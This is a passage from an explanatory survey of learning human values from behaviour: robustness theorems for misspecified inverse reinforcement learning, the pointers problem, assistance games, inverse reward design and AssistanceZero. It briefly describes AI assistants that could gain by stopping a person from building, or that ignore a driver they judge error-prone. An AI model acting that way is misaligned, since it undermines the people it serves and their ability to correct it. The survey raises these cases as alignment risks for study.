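Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. The work lowers her utility by 1, and the observer wants to infer R, the value she places on finishing. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never, because finishing early brings slightly more reward for the same work. After six days of waiting, an observer who assumes rational choice plus random noise is therefore very confident that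 R is less than 1, which would mean the task is not worth doing. When Alice finally does it, this observer attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns to roughly the original estimate of R. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which work today weighs much more than the same work tomorrow, never becomes confident that Alice does not care.

Long plans make a person's goals hard to infer, partly because records are incomplete. A website's logs may show a student reading course notes every evening, but not the exam or the job that the reading was for. Long plans also make predictive accuracy, the usual test of a model, less reliable. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve a goal on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys boring work correctly predicts 99 percent of the days. The correct theory can predict all of them, but only if the observer understands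 in detail how the work serves the goal, and small errors could bring its accuracy below 99 percent. An observer who then chose the more accurate theory would infer the wrong goal, and would expect the person to keep working even after a shortcut became available.

Steinhardt and Evans doubt that a correct theory would eventually beat incorrect ones by explaining more. They point out that language models which treated text as a chain of words had predicted the next word better than models with built-in grammatical structure. A theory that predicts well could also be wrong about what a person values. A smoker called Bob might keep smoking in almost any circumstances, even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that he values smoking would predict his behaviour well, but he may simply be addicted.

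### A driver who is wrong by two minutes

The estimate that quietness is worth 7 minutes to the quiet-road driver assumed that the driver knew how long each road took. Suppose instead that the driver overestimates the main road's time by 2 minutes on every trip, perhaps because of a bad experience with roadworks. The driver then believes that the 4-minute and 10-minute detours are 2 and 8 minutes long, so the same choices give the equations

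q − 2t = ln 3
q − 8t = −ln 3

The penalty per minute, t, is still about 0.37, but the value of quietness, q, is 1.83 instead of 2.56. Quietness is worth 5 minutes to this driver, but an analyst who does not know about the false belief will still calculate 7.

The wrong reward fits the record perfectly and will keep predicting the driver's choices for as long as the driver's mistaken belief lasts, so collecting more trips of the same kind will not expose the error. It does harm when a machine that knows the true times acts on it. If the detour takes 6 minutes, the machine chooses the quiet road, while a well-informed driver would prefer the main road by the equivalent of 1 minute. The machine chooses correctly when the detour is shorter than 5 minutes or longer than 7. The loss per trip is never more than 2 minutes, the size of the driver's mistake.

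### A definition of robustness

The question is whether errors always stay in proportion like this. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a general way to answer it. Let f be the behavioural model that the analyst assumes and g the one that the demonstrator actually follows. Each takes a reward function and returns a policy. If the true reward function is R*, the demonstrator's policy is g(R*). With unlimited data, the analyst learns this policy and settles on some reward function R′ for which

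f(R′) = g(R*)

The model f is robust to misspecification with g if every R′ that satisfies this equation is close enough to R*. In the 2023 paper, "close enough" meant that the two reward functions had the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they ranked all policies identically. This standard cannot tell a small error from a large one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore used a distance d and called f ε-robust if

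f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε

for every pair of candidate reward functions. The full definition adds three conditions. The error must also be no more than ε when the analyst's model is correct, f must be able to explain every policy that g can produce, and f and g must actually differ.

The choice of distance matters because reward functions with similar values can rank policies very differently. For example, multiplying a reward function by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two reward functions with almost the same values that rank every pair of policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate's distance avoids this by first removing everything that has no effect on the ranking. Among the versions of a reward function that differ only by potential shaping or by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes, it takes the one with the smallest numbers overall and scales it to a standard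 length. The distance is half the ordinary distance between the two scaled reward functions. It is 0 for reward functions that rank all policies identically, 1 for those that rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 for those that are unrelated. A reward function that treats all policies alike is exactly 0.5 away from any that does not.

### Consistency, discounting and transition probabilities

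An error in the consistency parameter β is harmless by this measure. If the analyst assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with one positive β and the real demonstrator has another, the inferred reward function still ranks all policies correctly, because the wrong β only multiplies every reward by a positive number. The same is true of the corresponding parameter in the maximum-entropy model.

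Skalse and Abate also proved that if the ranking of all policies has to be exactly right, a wrong β is the only error the Boltzmann-rational model can have, and a single β has to apply everywhere. For example, if a driver is careful by day and careless at night, an analyst who assumes the same care at all hours will conclude that the driver minds delay less at night.

The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates much more misspecification if the inferred reward only has to have the same optimal policies as the true one. The demonstrator then only needs to take every action at least occasionally and the best action most often in every state. The driver who is careless at night meets this condition, but the driver with the false belief does not. When the detour is 6 minutes, that driver takes the quiet road about 59 percent of the time, although the main road is better. The older model, which assumes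 that the demonstrator always acts optimally, is not robust to any misspecification even by this lower standard.

The other main parts of a behavioural model are the discount factor and the transition probabilities. In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that if either one is wrong, the inferred reward is no longer guaranteed to have exactly the right optimal policies. A year later, they showed that even a small error can lead to policies that are not similar to the right ones, though they had earlier presumed otherwise.

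Skalse and Abate's theorem about discounting applies when potential shaping does not affect the policies that the behavioural model produces, the analyst's discount factor differs at all from the demonstrator's, and the choice of action affects what happens next in at least one state. Under these conditions, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, whichever discount factor is used to compare the rewards. In the worst case, the analyst could infer a reward function about as unrelated to the true one as a blank one would be. The optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy models all meet the condition on shaping, and Skalse and Abate expect most models with ordinary exponential discounting to meet it too.

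The earlier side-street example, made a hundred times larger, shows how this happens. The inferred reward might include 9,000 extra points for turning into the street and a loss of 10,000 on the next step. These two amounts cancel at the analyst's discount factor of 0.9. If the driver's discount factor is 0.91, they add up to a penalty of 100 points for using a street the driver may not mind.

This matters in practice because estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, as Skalse and Abate note. They leave open whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounting, which was the better model of Alice.

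The theorem about transition probabilities is similar. It applies to any behavioural model that is unaffected by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. If the analyst's transition probabilities differ at all from those the demonstrator acts on, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. In the earlier example with rewards of −495 and 505, a change of one percentage point in the odds turned a good action into a bad one. There the environment had changed after the demonstrations, but the arithmetic is the same if the analyst or the demonstrator misjudged the odds.

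### Small departures from the predicted policy

Skalse and Abate also considered a demonstrator whose policy is always within a small distance δ of what the analyst's model predicts. They proved that, as long as the model can still explain the observed policy, the inferred reward is guaranteed to be within ε of the true one if and only if reward functions more than ε apart always lead to policies more than δ apart. Otherwise, a small departure from the model could make one person look like another with very different wishes.

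No continuous behavioural model meets this requirement for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. A model is continuous if a small change in the reward function causes only a small change in the policy. The Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy models are both continuous. The theorem assumes that the candidates include every reward function of some fixed overall size, and that the distance measure treats policies with nearly equal action probabilities as close.

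Weak preferences are enough to cause the problem. Suppose one driver values the quiet road at 0.01 more than the main road and another values it at 0.01 less. If both are Boltzmann-rational, the first takes the quiet road on 50.25 percent of trips and the second on 49.75 percent. Their policies are almost the same, but their reward functions are opposites, at the maximum distance of 1. Requiring larger rewards does not help, because potential shaping can make them arbitrarily large without changing either driver's behaviour. Limited data have the same effect as a slightly wrong model, since an estimated policy is never exactly the true one. Distinguishing either driver from someone who tosses a coin, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 150,000 trips.

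How much harm this result implies depends on how strong the person's preferences are, which Skalse and Abate's distance ignores. A driver who is almost indifferent between roads loses almost nothing if a machine picks the wrong one. But a driver with strong preferences who chooses nearly at random would leave the same record and could lose a great deal, and we can't tell the two drivers apart without knowing β.

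All the negative theorems describe the worst case, so a single pair of badly mismatched reward functions is enough to break the guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest that limiting the candidate reward functions could help. For example, if the analyst knows that only one particular transition ever earns a reward, an error in the discount factor does not change which policies are optimal. However, it is difficult to make sure that the limited set still includes the true reward.

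### When the reward error stays in proportion

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also began with a worst case but reached a more hopeful conclusion. They described the reward function with parameters θ and chose the values that make the demonstrations most probable. They proved that an adversary can design a small bias in a person's behaviour that leads to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

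Continuous actions, such as choosing a driving speed, make the construction possible. A record of 100 trips contains 100 exact speeds. Suppose a behavioural model is right about the driver except in narrow bands around those speeds, where it greatly exaggerates how often someone with the wrong reward function would drive at them. The bands can be so narrow that the model's overall predictions hardly change. But the method evaluates the model only at the recorded speeds, so it chooses the wrong reward. Such an error is unlikely to arise by accident because it would have to match the data in detail.

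The hopeful result assumes that a single reward function fits the data best and that the likelihood is strongly log-concave. Strong log-concavity means that the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, as a function of θ, curves downwards by at least some positive amount c in every direction. This rules out a flat ridge along which many reward functions fit about equally well.

The reason this helps takes only a few lines. Let L(θ) be the average log-likelihood under the analyst's model, let θ* be the true parameters, and let θ̂ be the parameters at the peak. Because the curve falls away from the peak at a minimum rate,

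L(θ̂) − L(θ*) ≥ (c/2) ‖θ̂ − θ*‖²

Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual choices and the analyst's predictions for someone with the true reward. This is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and it is zero only when they are the same. With unlimited data, no choice of θ can improve on L(θ*) by more than D, so

‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) D

The squared error in the reward is therefore at most proportional to the error in the behavioural model. Hong and colleagues apply this bound to demonstrators who misunderstand how their actions affect the world or who are short-sighted, and limit the reward error in terms of the size of the mistake.

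We can test the bound on the driver who is wrong by 2 minutes. Given the driver's true reward, the analyst's model predicts that the driver takes the quiet road on 59 percent of the 4-minute trips and 14 percent of the 10-minute trips. The actual figures are 75 and 25 percent. With equal numbers of each kind of trip, D is about 0.05. Over the relevant range, c is about 0.029, so by the bound the error can be at most 1.9. The actual error is 0.73, all of it in q. If the record contained only 4-minute trips, many pairs of q and t would fit equally well, so c would be zero and there would be no bound.

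Hong and colleagues tested the theory in a gridworld and in Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft. They used simulated demonstrators and data from 10 people. More accurate models of the demonstrators led to more accurate rewards, which agrees with the theory. This is useful evidence that errors in practice need not resemble the adversarial case. But 10 people is a small sample, and landing a spacecraft has an unusually clear goal.

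### Whether the results conflict

Two results about transition probabilities are both correct under their own assumptions, although they seem to contradict each other. Hong and colleagues bound the reward error that results when a demonstrator misunderstands these probabilities, while Skalse and Abate prove that no useful bound exists for even the smallest discrepancy.

Skalse and Abate's examples depend on pairs of reward functions that fit the behaviour equally well under one set of transition probabilities but disagree under another. Hong and colleagues exclude such pairs by assuming that only one reward function fits best. The quiet-road driver's reward has only two parameters, and two kinds of trip are enough to determine them, so a mistake about travel times can only show up in q. If the analyst allowed a separate reward for each combination of state, action and outcome, potential shaping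 and redistribution would be possible again, c would be zero, and the bound would disappear.

The groups also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the ordinary distance between reward parameters. The two nearly indifferent drivers, at 0.01 and −0.01, are only 0.02 apart by this measure but as far apart as possible by Skalse and Abate's. The ordinary distance better indicates how much a driver could lose on that choice, but only if the analyst knows the scale of the rewards.

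Skalse and Abate object that a unique best-fitting reward is rare in real problems. They also call strong log-concavity an opaque condition and point out that Hong and colleagues do not claim it usually holds, although Hong and colleagues do give examples, including one where it fails. The objection is fair, but a designer can sometimes make both assumptions true by allowing only a few well-chosen features and collecting demonstrations that involve different trade-offs between them. The resulting robustness comes largely from the designer's choice of features, which is part of a written objective. This supports the claim that demonstrations can reduce errors in a specification much more than the claim that they can replace one.

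### Values that depend on a person's picture of the world

The misspecification theorems assume that the true reward is a function of the states and actions in the machine's model. Wentworth (2020) disputes this in *The Pointers Problem*, arguing that people's values are functions of latent variables, which are things a person includes in their own picture of the world but does not observe directly.

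He imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is quietly happening in an obscure country. Unless the AI already knows that this matters enough to point out, the person will probably not notice it and will rank that world as equal to one without the genocide, even though they would much prefer the second. An AI that learned from the ranking would learn how good each world looks to the person, not how good it is by the person's own values. *the pointers problem distilled*, a short summary of the argument, adds the example of other people's happiness, which nobody can observe from the outside.

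A similar gap could arise for the quiet-road driver. Suppose the driver prefers that road because they believe a car there disturbs fewer people. The record contains routes, times and traffic levels, so IRL attaches the reward to quietness, which the driver uses only as evidence that fewer people will be disturbed. If the quiet road turns out to pass a hospital, the driver would want to avoid it, but the machine will keep using it. No reward function over the recorded variables can correct this, because it must assign the same reward to any two trips with the same recorded values.

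In this case, an analyst could add a variable for the number of people disturbed, along with a model of what the driver believes about that number. This works because disturbance can have the same definition in the driver's picture of the world and in the machine's model. Wentworth's broader concern is that a variable in a person's picture of the world may not correspond to anything in the machine's model, or to anything real. A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, separates several related problems that people call the pointers problem.

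Suppose a driver avoids a certain road because they don't want to disturb the ghosts there. A machine without ghosts in its model could learn to avoid the road, but for the wrong reason, so it would have no basis for choosing a route if someone built a bypass or the driver stopped believing in ghosts. It could also disregard the driver's preference because there are no ghosts to disturb. The driver's past choices do not show which of these the driver would want.

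## Theory: demonstrations as deliberate teaching

The theorems so far concern what an observer can infer from a person's behaviour. The fourth premise is that a machine that optimises the inferred reward does what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in the simple plan of learning a person's reward function and then optimising it.

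One flaw is that the machine would adopt the person's reward as its own. A machine that watches someone drink coffee every morning can correctly infer that the person values coffee, but it would then try to get coffee for itself. The remedy is to give the machine the fixed objective of maximizing the reward the person receives, and to use demonstrations only to learn what that reward is. The machine can then act differently from the person it watched, for example by making the coffee while the person washes.

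The other flaw, which is harder to repair, is that IRL assumes the demonstrator is doing the task efficiently, and performing a task efficiently is often a poor way to teach it. Someone who makes coffee quickly never shows where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. A good teacher would stop to show these things, and a good pupil would ask what the buttons do, but standard IRL allows for neither.

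### A game with one shared reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore model the person and the machine as two players in a game, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Researchers now use the name "assistance games" for the wider family of such models. At the start, chance picks a state of the world and a parameter θ, which determines the reward function. Both players know how likely each θ is, but only the person sees which one it is. At each step, both see the state, choose an action and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, so a pair of policies has a single value:

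J(π_H, π_R) = E[R(s₀, a₀ᴴ, a₀ᴿ; θ) + γR(s₁, a₁ᴴ, a₁ᴿ; θ) + …]

H is the human and R is the robot. Because they share a reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot benefits from learning, although neither receives a separate reward for doing so.

Games in which two players hold different private information are usually extremely hard to solve, because each player has to allow for everything the other may have seen. In CIRL the only private information is θ, which makes the problem much smaller. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the game to a problem for a single coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the machine an action and gives the person a rule that lists what to do for each possible θ. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a single-agent problem in which part of the state is hidden. With 1,000 states of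 the world and eight possible reward functions, the POMDP has 8,000 states. They proved that it has the same solutions as the game, and that the machine can play optimally by tracking only the current state of the world and its probabilities for θ.

The smaller problem is still difficult. If the person has three actions and there are eight possible reward functions, the coordinator must choose among 3⁸ = 6,561 rules at every step. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a related game, repeated many times, in which the person sees the state of the world but the assistant sees only the person's actions. They gave efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best pair of policies would earn, and proved that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally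 intractable.

### Expert and instructive demonstrations

A small example shows why a person might deliberately perform worse than they can. A person and a machine make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person first makes two items in any combination. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

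Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignores the machine makes two staples, worth 1.02. A machine that expects expert behaviour infers only that θ is below 0.5, so its best estimate is 0.25, and it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the machine infers that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 points on their own production and gains 4.1 on the machine's. In the solution Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive, the person makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, while an expert would do so only at exactly 0.5.

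They then tested the idea in a simulated grid, where the reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features. A simulated person steered a robot for the first half of each run. The robot inferred the weights by maximum-entropy IRL and acted alone, from a random position, for the second half. The expert demonstrator maximised reward. The instructive one chose the route τ with the highest value of

w · f(τ) − η‖f_w − f(τ)‖²

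where w is the true weights, f(τ) is the route's feature totals, and f_w is the totals that the robot would expect from someone with those weights. The number η sets how much reward the demonstrator sacrifices to teach. In one example, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned where that area was but little else. The instructive demonstrator visited both good areas.

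Instructive demonstrations led to lower regret and more accurate rewards across 500 random sets of weights for each number of features. The accuracy advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10. Regret also depended on how consistent the robot assumed the demonstrator to be, and was lowest when the robot expected behaviour between random and perfect.

The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot would learn, but real people do not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both players with a coordinated plan is "clearly infeasible in reality". Their result is still a warning for plain IRL, which assumes expert behaviour, because people who understand that a machine is learning from them have a reason to behave differently.

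Coordination can also fail badly. In an interview on Filan's podcast about AI risk research, Hadfield-Menell describes a person who ignores the maze in a training exercise and uses left and right turns as binary digits to spell out a reward function. This can convey any reward function, but a machine that decodes the message wrongly might minimise what the person wants. Ordinary imitation conveys less but is much safer, because it only requires people to do roughly what they want. In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) reports the same trade-off for a person who is still learning which of several options is best. Using choices purely as a code can give optimal learning, but if the machine's code differs from the person's, there is no lower limit on how badly the machine can perform.

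### A written reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward function is also communicating with a machine. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer intended, in the same way that IRL treats a demonstration. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment where they test them. Let w be the intended weights and w′ the written ones. Let μ(w′) be the average feature totals that the machine collects when it optimises w′ in the test environment. The probability that the designer writes w′ is then

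P(w′ | w) = exp(β w · μ(w′)) / Z(w)

where β measures the designer's skill and Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer might have written. This is the Boltzmann rule with reward functions as the options. Bayes' rule turns it round:

P(w | w′) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · μ(w′)) / Z(w)

Suppose a designer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass, and tests it where there is no lava. Every route there has a lava total of zero, so the intended weight on lava multiplies zero in the exponential and in every term of Z(w). The written reward therefore doesn't change the robot's beliefs about that weight, even if it gives lava a weight of 0.

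A robot that is uncertain about the reward for lava can still walk into it. If the weight on lava is equally likely to be 10 or −10, the average is 0, and a robot that maximises average reward will walk straight through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw a sample of plausible reward functions and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across them. Their design maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and their test maps were 5 percent lava. Their robot entered lava substantially less often than one that took the written reward literally.

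The method also helped when the robot had two sensors that agreed in the design environment but not in the test, where lava registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. The robot headed for a target that both sensors detected. The CoastRunners score had a similar fault.

In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square. It still tended to avoid lava when the designer's reward applied directly to the measurements. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

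A drawback of worst-case planning is that the robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest asking the designer further questions instead. They used simulated designers with one simple pattern of error, and the method needs a candidate reward close to the true one. Even so, the method gives a precise way to combine a written reward with other evidence, which supports the weak claim.

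### Misjudging whether a person is teaching

Interpreting a demonstration correctly requires knowing whether the demonstrator is teaching, because the same action means different things when they are and when they aren't. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that what a machine should infer from an action depends on the person's entire policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else.

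*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that needs to learn whether it may walk on some grass. A literal demonstrator just does the task, and takes the grass or the pavement equally often if both are allowed. A pedagogic demonstrator is trying to teach, and so always walks on the grass if it is allowed. Suppose grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden at the start, and the person takes the pavement. A robot that expects a literal demonstrator lowers the probability that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3, while one that expects a teacher lowers it to zero. If the person was not teaching, the second robot has become certain on weak evidence.

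Milli and Dragan proved that this mistake is never better than the opposite one. Let U be the payoff that the person and the robot share, let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and pedagogic person, and let R₀ and R₁ be the robots that expect each of them. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot is the best possible partner for the person it expects. The middle one holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with the literal robot as a person who isn't teaching. A robot that underestimates its teacher misses some information but still does at least as well as it would with a literal person.

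They checked this with demonstrations that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. Each person moved through a grid with a goal worth 10 points and tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own points. Others knew that a learner would see their demonstration, and also earned money for the learner's points.

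As the theorem predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the robot that expected teaching when people were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. With simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the robot that expected teaching did better. The real teachers therefore differed from the model, even though researchers had fitted it to these data. The teaching model described only 70 percent of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell by ten percentage points to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the shortfall, so people must have differed from the model in other ways too.

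Milli and Dragan fitted a model of the teachers that mixed literal and pedagogic choices. It predicted people's actions far better, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They show how this can happen with a small example in which two models both predict that people with goal A never take action 3, so anyone who takes it must have goal B. The first model predicts more accurately how often people with goal B take action 3, which doesn't help infer the goal because the action already reveals it. The second model is more accurate about action 2, which people with either goal sometimes take. On nine recorded choices, the first model gives the actions four times the probability that the second does, but the second identifies the goals better.

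This is a serious obstacle to choosing a behavioural model by how well it predicts. Milli and Dragan warn against replacing the problem of specifying an objective with an equally hard problem of "human specification".

### AssistanceZero

For several years, researchers solved assistance games only in toy settings, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, with each position holding one of ten block types (including air). The assistant can also place and break blocks, but cannot see the person's plan. Both players gain a point for each correct change and lose one for each incorrect change.

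A standard reinforcement-learning method, PPO, mostly failed. Early in training, nearly every block the assistant placed was wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even after careful adjustments, it built only 7 percent of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building. The shared reward in an assistance game removes that incentive.

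AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network learns to predict the finished house, the person's next action and the value of the current position, and suggests actions. A search program uses these predictions to simulate possible futures and pick a good action, much as AlphaZero does in chess. In the same test, the assistant built 27 percent of the house.

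The assistant also needed simulated people to train with, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human player. Two used reinforcement learning to build houses as well as possible, one of them with some randomness that approximates Boltzmann-rational choice. These two models finished about 80 percent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 percent, and assistants trained with them did worst. Models that cloned recorded behaviour predicted individual actions well but built too slowly, because their errors accumulated. The best assistants trained with a model that combined cloning and planning. This combined model learned from only 18 recorded sessions by five people, and half of the sessions included a human helper.

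The main test used 16 new participants. Each built the same house five times: once for practice, then once alone, once with AssistanceZero, once with a human expert, and once with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper. The order of the last four varied. None of the houses had appeared in training. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them.

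This is good evidence that assistance games can be solved at a useful scale, but weaker evidence that they solve outer alignment. Laidlaw and colleagues wrote the scoring rule themselves, so the assistant only had to learn which house to build. They also gave every participant a plan to follow, so they knew the goal behind each recorded action and didn't have to separate goals from mistakes. Outside a game, researchers can't assign people their values, so that problem remains.

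### Russell's case for uncertainty

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the work on CIRL, inverse reward design and AssistanceZero, sees uncertainty about the objective as the basis of a new approach to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he gives three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Since people may be unable to put their values into words, he wants machines that respond to those values whatever they turn out to be. In another essay, he argues that this uncertainty makes machines more robust, controllable and deferential.

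An uncertain machine might defer to a person because asking can lead to a better result on average. Suppose a car's computer is considering a new route that has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 points to the driver and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Taking the route without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average. If the computer asks first and the driver always answers correctly, the average is 6, because the driver rejects the bad route. A computer that was certain of the 10 points would gain nothing by asking.

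The benefit depends on the computer's model of the driver. If the driver answers wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e points, so a computer that estimates that e is above 40 percent will ignore the driver. An incorrect model can also make a machine overconfident. For example, more trips by the driver who was wrong by two minutes would only make an observer more confident in the wrong reward, and so less likely to ask.

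A machine can recover from giving the true reward function too low a probability, but not from leaving it out of the set of reward functions it considers. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a recommender system, for example, may record how much people use a website but not how much they regret it. In his dissertation, he shows that a robot whose model omits something the person cares about may go on making mistakes indefinitely. He regards assistance games mainly as a tool for analysis, and doubts that building current AI systems around them would by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk, because these systems' methods for tracking uncertainty are not good enough.

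The main objection to Russell's approach is that it still relies on the behavioural-model premise. The machine needs a correct model of the human, and that model must now also cover how people teach, answer questions and react to the machine. The theorems on human irrationality also apply to people's answers and corrections.

One response is to learn the model from data, as Laidlaw and colleagues did. This works when researchers know what the people in the data were trying to do, but Milli and Dragan's results show that even then, better predictions need not lead to better inferences. Another is to make the machine less sensitive to errors in the model. Milli and Dragan suggest interpreting people literally and designing simpler machines that are easier to teach. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to language-model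 agents that ask questions. In its tests, it deliberately gives the agent a different user model from the one that simulates users. This is a fairer test than using the same model for both, though a real person could differ from both models in the same way.

A more radical reply is to stop inferring goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a programming assistant to write only the text that a language model can easily predict, which leaves the important design decisions to the programmer. The assistant doesn't need a model of what the programmer wants, but the method still assumes that people are happy to hand over the predictable parts. It also loses much of IRL's appeal, since an assistant that hasn't inferred the goal cannot find a better way to reach it.

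## Experiments with simulated and human demonstrators

To measure how wrong IRL is about a demonstrator's goals, an experimenter needs to know those goals. With a simulated demonstrator this is easy. The experimenter writes a reward function, programs a demonstrator that pursues it with a chosen bias, runs IRL on the behaviour and compares the result with the original reward. With people, the behaviour is real, but there is no known reward function to compare with. An experimenter can assign participants a goal, such as winning a video game, and hope they adopt it, or can guess their goals from what they do and say.

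Experimenters who guess what their human participants prefer face the same problem they are studying. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that guessing requires an assumption about which biases affect people's behaviour and their reports about themselves. If that assumption is wrong, the experimenters will still be wrong about what their participants prefer. People also have several biases at once, so experimenters can't recruit someone who is short-sighted but otherwise perfectly rational. Simulation avoids both difficulties, but a simulated demonstrator makes only the mistakes programmed into it.

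### Temptation on the way to lunch

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who walk across a small grid to find somewhere to eat. The walkers may have false beliefs about which places are open, and may discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how impatient the person is. If k is 1 and each step is a day, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 today. But they prefer $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44 today, to $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23. Thirty days later, the same person will change their mind and take the $100.

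Suppose a donut shop is worth 10 to a walker and a vegetarian café is worth 20. The shop is 5 steps away, and the café is 8 steps away by a route that passes the shop. With k = 1, the café is worth 20/9 = 2.2 at the start and the shop 10/6 = 1.7, so the walker sets out for the café. One step from the shop, the café is worth 4 and the shop 5, so the walker goes in for a donut. Evans and colleagues call a walker who fails to foresee this naive. A sophisticated walker foresees it and might take a 10-step route that avoids the shop, because the café is still worth 20/11 = 1.8 by that route.

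The method is Bayesian IRL with a wider range of behavioural models. It uses the observed routes to calculate the probability of each of many possible walkers, who differ in their preferences, beliefs, consistency and impatience. In one test, a walker ate at the donut shop on two trips and took a detour to the café on a third. The method gave a probability of 0.59 that this walker preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the café trip only as noise.

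Evans and colleagues then compared the method with human judgement. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 27 thought the walker preferred the café. That split could easily be chance, but it shows that many people do not assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one. In another test, 120 people already had evidence that the walker liked the café and knew where everything was. They gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Another 71 people, who had no such evidence, wrote their own explanations. They more often mentioned ordinary preferences or false beliefs, such as that the walker on the detour was heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The method and the participants agreed on the three most plausible explanations for each route.

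These participants judged other people's behaviour and did not demonstrate anything themselves. Their agreement with the method therefore shows that its assumptions about motives are roughly the same as people's. This fits Mindermann and Armstrong's view that people share such assumptions, but is not evidence that the assumptions are correct.

### Mistakes that reveal what someone wants

We might expect a perfectly rational demonstrator to be the easiest to learn from. Chan and colleagues expected this too, and found the opposite. They started from the equation that a rational planner uses to value each state:

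V(s) = max E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The maximum is over the available actions, and the expectation is over the next state s′. Changing one part of this equation at a time produced eight kinds of irrational demonstrator. For example, replacing the maximum with a Boltzmann rule adds noise, and lowering γ makes the demonstrator short-sighted. An optimistic demonstrator exaggerates the probabilities of good outcomes.

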